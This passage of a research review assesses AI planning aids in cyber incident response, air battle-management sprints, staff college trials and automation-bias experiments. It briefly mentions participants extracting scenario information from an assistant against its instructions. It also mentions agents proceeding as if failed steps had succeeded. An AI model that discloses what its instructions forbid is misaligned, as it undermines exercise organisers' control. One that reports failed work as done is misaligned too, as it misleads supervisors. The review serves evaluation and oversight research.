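Security analysts in companies write much smaller plans, for single incidents. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compares analysts' actions in 200 real incidents from the financial sector with plans by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose from a list of five actions, and a program checked their plans for actions that required approval but did not have it.

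When the prompt didn't include the rules, 54 percent of GPT-5.2's plans and 36 percent of Claude's broke a rule. Adding the rules reduced GPT-5.2's figure to 47 percent but raised Claude's to 87 percent. None of the analysts' plans broke a rule.

The analysts' perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approvals from how they had categorised the analysts' tasks. Of the models' 466 violations, 431 involved restoring a machine, an action that never appeared in the analysts' records as the researchers had categorised them. The models also had to return a bare list of actions and could not add "ask for approval first". The result therefore mainly shows that the models proposed restoring machines much more readily than the analysts did.

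The checking program removed all 466 actions without removing anything the analysts had done, which is a good reason to check the finished plan with fixed rules instead of relying on the prompt. But 515 of the 800 model plans left out resets of administrator passwords and other credentials that the analysts had carried out, and the program did not correct this because no rule required the resets. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) suggested having a model look for risks that people had overlooked in existing response plans, with people keeping final responsibility.

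Variation between a model's answers can also serve as a warning. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have a model suggest several next actions and predict how long recovery would take after each. They then calculate how consistent the predictions are:

consistency = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here N is the number of suggestions, Tᵢ is the predicted time after each one, T̄ is their average, and β determines how much disagreement lowers the consistency. For example, if β is 0.1, predictions of 6, 6 and 7 hours give a consistency of 0.98, while 3, 8 and 13 hours give 0.19. If the threshold is 0.5, the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted time in the first case. In the second, it withholds a recommendation and seeks feedback from an expert or a test on a copy of the network.

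On four public datasets, this method shortened recovery by up to 30 percent compared with leading 2025 models. But like comparing several drafts, it can't detect a mistake that all the suggestions share.

### Giving an agent an expert's plan

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested whether agents do better with an expert's plan than with their own. The agents carried out simulated attacks on an isolated test network, so the task was offensive and included execution. The comparison is still useful for planning because the same agent was tested with both kinds of plan. The table gives the tasks completed in the best run of each kind.

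| Model | Simpler scenario, expert's plan | Simpler scenario, own plan | Harder scenario, expert's plan | Harder scenario, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | – | – |

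The agents completed a larger share of the expert's plan in seven of the nine comparisons. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because each model wrote its own list of tasks and some lists were easier than others. The expert had also solved both scenarios by hand before writing the plans. Real planners don't have that advantage, so the results are better evidence about the value of a correct plan than about the value of expert planners.

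Counting completed tasks can also mislead a supervisor. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of its 20 tasks in the simpler scenario but still reached the objective by another route. In other runs, agents continued as if a failed step had succeeded and got stuck later.

In a follow-up, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had five language models read the logs of the best runs and identify what had held each agent back. For the four models with the most complete results, the main problem depended on the scenario. In the simpler scenario, it was planning in all four runs that used the agents' own plans. When the agents used the expert's plan, it was execution in three runs, and execution and planning tied in the fourth.

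In the harder scenario, the pattern was nearly reversed. The main problem was usually execution when the agents used their own plans, and planning or a failure to adapt when they used the expert's plan. In the latter case, the judges concluded all 20 times that the agents hadn't meaningfully changed their approach when something failed. So even when an expert writes the plan, someone still needs to check whether its assumptions continue to hold. These diagnoses are tentative, because no human experts checked them and the judges often disagreed.

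Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, found in a simulated defence that success also depends on what carries out the plan. A planner chose which part of the network to protect for the next five steps. An executor then chose whether to set up a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. On a network of 1,010 machines, a scripted attacker spread to another machine in 18 percent of steps when software trained for that network filled both roles. This fell to 11.8 percent with the language model Llama-3.3-70B as planner only, and to 1 percent with the same model in both roles.

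Three language models produced identical results as planners on that network, which suggests that the planner's choices had little effect on what the trained executor did. The experiment didn't pair a trained planner with a language model as executor, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from execution alone. It also used only one random seed, and choosing a part of a network is a much smaller task than writing an operations plan. Model size didn't guarantee success either, as a model of similar size that specialised in cybersecurity let the attacker spread in 14.5 percent of steps when it was both planner and executor.

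## Exercises and classroom trials with planning staffs

Staff who use a planning aid have to read, debate and correct its output, usually against a deadline. Exercises can measure how well they do this, but the best-known ones, the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), have mostly produced figures about the software. In DASH, companies spend two weeks building tools alongside the intended users, who are air battle managers. These managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, so their work is faster and narrower than a planning staff's.

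### DASH 2 and the 400-fold figure

At DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target. This is targeting rather than planning, but it resembles the step where a planner assigns resources to a course of action. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one captain explained that the solution may combine weapons on two aircraft with a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding the whole combination is slow.

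Major General Robert Claude said the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes using traditional methods, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the staff needed 320 seconds per option (960 ÷ 3) and the software 0.8 seconds (8 ÷ 10), making the software 400 times faster.

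How much faster the software was depends on what one counts. The staff took 120 times longer to produce a first set of three options than the software took to produce ten. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. None of these figures includes the time people need to check the options.

The software's options had to be checked because, as Claude warned, they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said, for example, that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A reviewer can easily miss this error because the weapon, aircraft and target are all real and the proposal looks normal.

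The Department of War's account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Claude's warning and the official claim can both be true. People make mistakes too, but software that is just as accurate can leave a reviewer with far more errors to find because it produces more options. If the staff and the software are each right 70 percent of the time, the staff's three options will contain about one bad one, while the software's ten will contain about three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At the same error rate, about 90 of those 300 would be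 bad.

Checking can quickly use up the time saved in drafting. In the review-time model, the net saving is S − nt, where S is the drafting time saved, n is the number of options checked and t is the extra checking time per option. The software saved 15 minutes and 52 seconds of drafting. With ten options, that saving disappears once extra checking reaches about 95 seconds per option. At three minutes per option, checking all ten takes half an hour, and the staff finishes 14 minutes later than it would have without the software. If it checks only three, it still saves about seven minutes. With 300 options, the staff would break even at around three seconds each.

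A crew would not read 300 options, but the tools ranked their recommendations, so it could look at only the first few. The crew would then depend on the ranking, and a tool that ignores cloud may put the infrared weapon near the top every time. An ordinary program could catch this error by comparing each weapon's sensor with the forecast, much as a program caught missing approvals in the incident-response plans. Claude said that a two-week sprint left no time to build in such checks. A staff that buys such a tool should probably ask for these checks before asking for more options.

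### What 97 percent viable meant in DASH 3

DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. Its task was closer to planning, as the tools had to generate battle courses of action, which are sequences of actions that fit the commander's intent, such as a bomber's route and the tankers, jammers and cyber support the bomber needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the best tool produced options in under a minute and that 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

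Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that a plan was viable, roughly, if it could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. This tests feasibility, but a feasible plan can still be a bad one. At the port, the team could certainly cut the link between the business network and the cranes, but that might not be worth the delay to loading. A viability score also does not measure whether the options differ usefully, so a tool could score well by offering ten versions of the same safe route.

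Henley doesn't explain who judged the options, how many there were, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. An older experiment was more careful about this. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes tests, published in 2002, of CADET, a planning aid for army brigades that long predates generative AI. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios. The researchers gave the software's plans the same visual style as the human ones. The grades were essentially the same, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the staffs' took about 16 person-hours. Matching the style matters even more with generative AI, because polished prose could easily raise a grade.

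The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Picking out the best tool after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is. For example, if seven tools each produced viable options 80 percent of the time and each was scored on 20 options, the best would score about 91 percent on average, purely by luck. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, so the best tool very likely did outperform the people in this experiment. But a fair estimate would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

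The operators also worked under difficult conditions, Ohlund told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. The 48 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how experienced planners perform on familiar problems, but it may be a reasonable guide to a crisis in which a staff suddenly has to use another service's equipment.

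Both sides received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance. The people tended to forget or misremember details, which software does not do. This is probably the most useful finding of DASH 3 for planning staffs, because it identifies a job that planners can reasonably leave to a program, such as keeping track of forty missile ranges.

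However, the winning company had first prepared the documents for its software. According to Ohlund, it "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text. In the cyber comparison, too, the best plans came from agents that had received hand-picked context. In both cases people did part of the mission analysis before timing began, and the published time of under a minute excludes that work. To get the same result, a headquarters would have to repeat the preparation whenever the data changes. If that takes two hours, the tool is still worthwhile for a staff with fifty questions that day, but a staff with one question would finish sooner by hand.

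The tools mostly did not have to account for weather. The simulation could not fully represent it, so organisers announced events such as an airfield closure by hand, a practice known as white carding, and left the crews to deal with them. Weather caused the error Claude cited from DASH 2, so the 97 percent figure is not evidence that the developers had solved that problem. Ohlund also reported that his team had not observed any hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). That is encouraging, but the tools worked from a small set of prepared documents, and Henley doesn't specify which tools used language models, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot.

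First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. Her figure is an impression of how complete an option was, so it is consistent with the 97 percent viability score, which is the share of options that could work. Together, the two figures suggest that most options were feasible but that some still needed human work. The published minute does not include the time for that work either. Nguyen's trust in the tool grew as she used it, which is useful only if that trust matches the tool's accuracy in conditions the trial left out.

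Generating these options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If a staff spends five hours on a plan and 19 minutes of that on this step, cutting the step to one minute shortens the whole process by 6 percent. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Whether people do better with the tool

The most informative comparison for human oversight is between people with the tool and similar people without it. A tool that scores 97 percent alone might do better with a human reviewer, or worse if the reviewer rejects good options. The DASH experiments were set up to test this. According to the Department of War, the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared human-only teams with human-machine teams on speed, quantity and quality, but its announcement gives no scores for the combined teams. The closest thing to a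 score is an airman's recollection, reported by DefenseScoop, that the process took about ten minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the tools.

The 2026 experiments have not filled this gap. In May, the Air Force combined three kinds of tools in one exercise. One recommended ways to act on a target, another chose a weapon or other capability, and a third built courses of action around that choice. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. A week later, with the tool, the team completed five or six in the same time.

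This at least compares people with and without the software, and the gain is large enough to take seriously. But it is one captain's account of one team, which had another week of practice before the second measurement, and it includes no viability score. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis of the data was continuing and that the first trends resembled earlier results.

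A quality score matters more when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. A person who checks only the final course of action may not notice that the first tool misjudged the target. Checking the first output before the other tools build on it would be better, although each extra check slows the process.

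Another sprint followed in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. The Air Force has therefore collected the right kind of data, but the article includes none of the results. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Viability will be a weaker measure for these problems, because several options may be feasible and the difficulty lies in choosing between them.

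Ohlund also uses "on the loop" in an unusual way, which could confuse anyone who compares these trials with policy documents. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a person on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop, because nothing proceeds without their approval. But the person no longer helps create the options, and so has less knowledge to judge them with.

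One small experiment with a full published comparison found that a language-model assistant did not help. In Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, ten people protected a simulated site by sending units such as a drone, a guard or a patrol boat to investigate threats. Each person did an easy and a busy version, both with and without the assistant, which suggested the next step. The task was tactical, so it tested attention under pressure rather than planning.

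In the busy version, which had 14 threats, people investigated 83.6 percent of them without the assistant and 67.1 percent with it, a difference of about two threats. They fully resolved about the same share either way (42.1 percent without it and 41.4 percent with it). Eye tracking suggests that people investigated fewer threats with the assistant because they spent around a fifth of their time looking at its text, which left less time for watching the site. Yet they rarely asked it a substantial question. The assistant also falsely placed the main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and confirmed that extra armed units were available when there were none.

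The participants were civilian employees of the simulation company CAE with no military experience, the task was simple enough that advice may have added little, and the language models date from 2024. A better assistant with a shorter display might well have produced a different result. But the study shows why a tool's own score isn't enough, since the people who received suggestions investigated fewer threats even though Price and colleagues found most of the suggestions credible.

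In this study, the assistant had access to the files that set up the scenario, and some participants got it to reveal what would happen next, although its instructions forbade this. This is a practical risk for anyone who runs exercises, because a planning staff could produce an excellent plan through advance knowledge of the scenario rather than good planning.

Planning staffs have more time, and an older trial with army officers was more favourable. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth. One planned by hand and the other used a set of decision aids that included CADET. The organisers worried that the aids would encourage planning by recipe, but the paper reports no evidence of this and suggests that faster exploration could encourage unconventional options. With only one team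 using each method, the trial can't separate the effect of the aids from differences between the officers.

### Classroom trials at the Marine Command and Staff College

The Marine Corps has tried language models in slower planning, where a team has days to produce a plan. In an early pilot, a volunteer team from Scale AI built a planning aid called Hermes for students at the School of Advanced Warfighting. Jensen and Tadross (2023) report in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* that students used Hermes to ask about regional economics and an adversary's doctrine, and that it did well on doctrine, though such models tend to struggle with distances and counting. The pilot, which they call illustrative, did not compare plans made with and without the aid, and Tadross worked for Scale AI.

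The Marine Command and Staff College ran a longer trial in 2024–25, in which a few students had access to a language-model tool during four of the year's five planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025), a faculty member and a graduate of the college, found that students used it most at the start of the process, above all in mission analysis. They attribute this to the need in mission analysis for new ideas and questions, which later steps narrow down and organise.

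Students also used the tool more when they worked outside their own specialty. An army artillery officer was much keener to use it when assigned as a logistics or information planner. In the final and largest exercise, more students held posts that matched their training, and those who consulted the tool often found that it repeated what they already knew.

This is sensible for someone who wants to learn the basics quickly, but it creates a problem for oversight. The artillery officer can recognise a bad answer about artillery but probably not one about fuel supply, so he relies on the tool most where he is least able to check it. Mission analysis is also the step where MA-Bench found so many omissions. A staff can reduce the risk by having a specialist read anything a non-specialist produced with the aid. At the port, if the intelligence analyst used the aid to describe the crane controls,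 one of the network analysts should check that paragraph.

Students often asked each other questions and refined their products together instead of prompting the tool. Chapa and Cantu treat this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, but it may have improved the plans. A colleague can ask why a question matters, and may know something that is not in any document, such as a contractor's visit to the port in the spring. Nobody compared the quality of the discussions with that of the tool's answers, so the trial can't show which was better. It does suggest that a planning aid designed for one person at a keyboard fits poorly with how planning teams work.

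Inexperience also reduced use of the tool. Many students began with enthusiasm but became frustrated when they struggled to get anything useful from it. Chapa and Cantu recommend practice on realistic scenarios and coaching by colleagues. If nobody in the unit has the expertise, leaders should first train a few people who can teach the others.

Their main recommendation is to change how the planning team works. Team leaders would write prompt templates in advance so that members could use the tool to evaluate their own work. Planning guides would require the team to bring in AI output at set checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment.

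The port team's mission analysis template could require each assumption to be listed with the date of its supporting document, which would expose the outdated diagram. A template with a vaguer question, such as whether the analysis is complete, would invite a reassuring answer.

Compulsory checkpoints could also make oversight worse. A team that must include AI output may adopt it just to satisfy the requirement, especially late at night. Chapa and Cantu want members to compare their own analysis with the tool's, so a checkpoint should ensure that members write theirs before they see the tool's. It should also let the team record that the tool added nothing. Otherwise the experts who found its answers redundant would have to report them as useful.

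The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from surveys in which students described their own behaviour and from usage data visible to the supplier. Usage data can show when students opened the tool but not whether it improved the plan, and the college did not judge success by the quality of the plans. Students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, but they may already have been good at writing prompts. Use may also have declined for reasons unrelated to the kind of thinking involved, such as the novelty wearing off. The pattern by specialty is more convincing because it has a plausible explanation and appeared when the same students changed posts.

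### Smaller staffs and the loss of redundancy

Some researchers conclude from such results that headquarters should shrink. There is a strong military reason to want this, because a smaller headquarters is harder to find and easier to move. A photograph in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much since Napoleon* (2025) maps the electronic emissions of a brigade training in California, and the brigade's command posts appear bright red.

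*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report by Jensen and Strohmeyer for CSIS, a Washington research centre, examines three designs for a staff that works with AI agents. They favour the "Adaptive" model, in which agents and people continually correct each other's work. According to American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), the team considered how staffs would handle a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes on key targets there and an invasion. The report's summary claims that smaller, faster staffs generate better options more quickly than large ones, but it gives no measurements. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge planning project and would benefit if headquarters replaced staff with agents.

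Jensen and Strohmeyer also want people to verify the agents' recommendations and to take over if networks fail. Those duties limit how far a staff can shrink. Suppose a headquarters cuts a planning section from twelve people to four because agents do two-thirds of the work. If the connection to the agents fails, the four will need about three times as long as the original twelve to do the same work, assuming they still know how to do all of it. The connection is most likely to fail during an attack, when a delay would do the most harm.

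Richards and Arrington are more cautious about where to cut staff. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, such as the people who combine intelligence reports or keep running estimates (each section's continuously updated assessments). They would largely preserve the part that coordinates this information and is accountable for it. They also acknowledge that spare staff help a headquarters keep working through a broken network link or the loss of a section chief in a crisis.

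If an officer is unavailable 10 percent of the time because of sleep, illness or other duties, a function with one specialist is unstaffed 10 percent of the time. With two specialists whose absences are independent, this falls to 1 percent. An AI agent can draft in an absent specialist's place, but it can't approve its own draft, and the remaining officers may lack the knowledge to check it. The Marine students' experience suggests that officers would use the agent heavily in this situation.

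The division of work that Richards and Arrington propose also raises Bainbridge's problem of fading skills and knowledge. If agents take over the running estimates, the officers who coordinate and answer for the plan lose colleagues who could tell them when a figure looks wrong. Regular practice without the agents would preserve some of this knowledge, but the headquarters would need enough people to do it.

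Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test alternative staff designs at one headquarters, which is a better next step than cutting posts on the basis of DASH 3. The pilot should compare the full staff without agents, the full staff with them and a reduced staff with them, to separate the effect of the agents from the effect of having fewer people. Judges should grade the plans without knowing which staff wrote them, as the CADET researchers tried to arrange. The organisers should also disconnect the agents without warning partway through some runs, and remove a section chief in others, to see how long the smaller staff takes to recover.

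## Experiments on when soldiers follow or reject AI advice

The DASH trials compared people with software, but little was published about how well people judged the software's suggestions. Controlled experiments test that judgement directly, but most of the military ones concern targets rather than plans, and their results seem to conflict. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice from an algorithm, while Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from an AI system than from human officers. In Australia, AI labels made no significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot.

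### How a change of answer measures reliance

In the most informative experimental design, participants make a judgement alone, receive advice, and then keep or change their answer. If someone calls an aircraft hostile but switches after being advised that it is friendly, they probably followed the advice. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice changed people's minds or they already agreed with it.

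Following advice helps only when the advice is right, so counting switches is not enough. The table gives the four possible results of following or rejecting right or wrong advice. Automation bias appears as following wrong advice. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is good enough to follow. The figures describe two invented reviewers, A and B, who each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

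| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use (A: 76, B: 64) | Algorithm aversion (A: 4, B: 16) |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias (A: 4, B: 16) | Correct rejection (A: 16, B: 4) |

Both reviewers accept 80 recommendations, but A makes 92 correct decisions and B only 68, because B accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. B would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything unread. A shows calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. An organisation can easily collect acceptance rates from its software, but those rates would not distinguish A from B.

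*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot missiles' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Georgia Tech (2026) lists the case among older examples in a discussion of automation bias. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

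"Identified" may be too strong, since the crew had to work out what the plane was from its altitude, speed and radio signals. Still, the Navy's investigation supports the second reading, because it found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. It is hard to tell from such a case whether people distrusted the output or misread it. The remedies differ, since training in when to trust a system won't help a crew that misreads the display.

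### What slight knowledge of AI does

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had either seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

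In most test rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent further up and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

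The differences are modest, and they count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 25 percent therefore measures how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them. The estimate for the top of the index is also uncertain because few participants scored that high. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Another of their analyses comes closer to testing good judgement because it looks at whether participants' switches corrected a mistake or created one. It includes people who had done poorly in practice. About half of the switches were corrections among those with the least AI background, roughly the rate expected from guessing, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

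If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make officers rely more on a planning aid before they learn when to doubt it. But the survey did not test a course, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they look at pictures.

Skill at the task also mattered. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right. The best performers switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm had been tested and 16 percent when it was still in testing, while the weakest performers switched at about the same rate for both. The Marine students likewise used their tool most when working outside their own specialty.

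A human analyst with extensive training was an exception. People switched around 24 percent of the time after this analyst's advice, however well they had done during practice. This could matter in a headquarters, where an aid's paragraph often reaches the commander under an officer's name. If the port team's intelligence analyst pastes in the aid's description of the crane controls, a skilled reader may trust it as much as the analyst's own work. If the aid's paragraphs were marked, the reader would at least know which ones to question.

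Information about testing also had little effect on people with below-average trust in AI. A unit that publishes good test results for its planning aid may therefore persuade only those who were already willing to use it.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

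The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds and the public in 11.6 percent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, without explaining the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

Cadets switched their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference. The public responded little to either the testing or the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were better calibrated. The cadets did respond sensibly to what the survey told them, but this could not have made them more accurate, because the researchers had randomised the advice and the tested adviser was no more likely to be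 right than the untested one.

The stronger evidence comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9.0 percent of the rounds counted and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but these rounds include ones where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

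The real gap may be wider, because the cadets probably had more chances to be misled. In a task with two possible answers, a person can switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right and the public got 52 percent, so the cadets probably started with the right answer more often.

The results on algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets, and conclude that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. They describe the test as covering only advice that contradicted the first answer, but they count 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580). The "rejections" therefore probably include people who had already given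 the right answer and had no reason to change it.

This would inflate the rates considerably. Suppose half the advice is right and a cadet's first answer is right 77 percent of the time. A cadet who accepted every correction would still be counted as averse in about 38 percent of rounds (0.5 × 0.77). For a member of the public whose first answer is right 52 percent of the time, the figure would be 26 percent. There could therefore be a real difference in the cadets' favour even if both published rates are about 45 percent. The experiment is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice, but weak evidence of how often they rejected right advice.

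### Why the comparison can't show that training worked

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making explains the cadets' results, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They compared two groups that differed in many ways besides training, and they did not train either group themselves.

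The public took the survey in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, while the cadets took it in 2025. In response to this gap, Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of participants' first answer but less convincing for their decision to trust an algorithm, which three years of using chatbots could easily have changed.

West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were more often male and studying science or engineering. They all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Effort may have differed too. The public scored 52 percent on a choice between two answers, barely better than chance, which suggests that many of them either hadn't understood the task or weren't trying very hard. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and received a little course credit for finishing.

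The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, but the model can't adjust for motivation or the year of the survey. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this model either. We would expect some sign of an effect if the cadets did better mainly because they knew more about AI. Practice in making decisions under pressure, or taking the exercise seriously, may explain as much of their advantage as AI knowledge does.

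West Point could test the effect of its AI lessons fairly easily by randomly assigning half of a class to take them before the experiment and the other half afterwards. Both halves would then come from the same year, have been selected in the same way and have the same incentives. Kahn and colleagues also want to repeat the study with sergeants and mid-career officers, who are closer to the people who review plans.

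### Whether explanations improve judgement

The largest of these experiments on serving personnel found aversion to AI. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025) had earlier set out two possibilities: people might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it is hard to hold anyone accountable.

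*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

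The Israeli study uses "aversion" to compare AI with human sources, while the four-cell table compares advice with the truth. Suppose that only 60 percent of proposed strikes are justified, whoever proposes them, and that personnel approve 90 percent of those from officers and 80 percent of those from AI. They are more averse to AI than to officers, yet at least a quarter of the AI-proposed strikes they approve are unjustified. Preferring human sources could also be reasonable if they are more reliable.

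The abstract, quoted in full in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), adds that explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations". A higher approval rate does not establish this. For example, if 80 of 100 recommendations are sound, personnel without explanations might approve 60, of which 48 are sound and 12 unsound. With explanations, they might approve 70. If the explanations merely reassure them, the 70 might consist of 56 sound and 14 unsound recommendations. If the explanations help them judge, the 70 might consist of 65 sound and 5 unsound. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the number of unsound recommendations approved rises from 12 to 14 in the first and falls to 5 in the second.

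Shereshevsky reports how often people approved strikes but not how often they were right to. Measuring accuracy would require cases with an agreed answer, and experienced lawyers disagree about whether civilian harm is excessive. A researcher could still plant factual errors in some recommendations, such as an outdated address, and test whether explanations help people find them.

However, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites studies in which users trusted explanations too much or held more firmly to their existing beliefs. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs make people check the output independently.

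The content of a planning aid's explanation probably matters more than whether the aid gives one. At the port, an explanation that cited the network diagram without its date would only make the false claim about the cranes more convincing.

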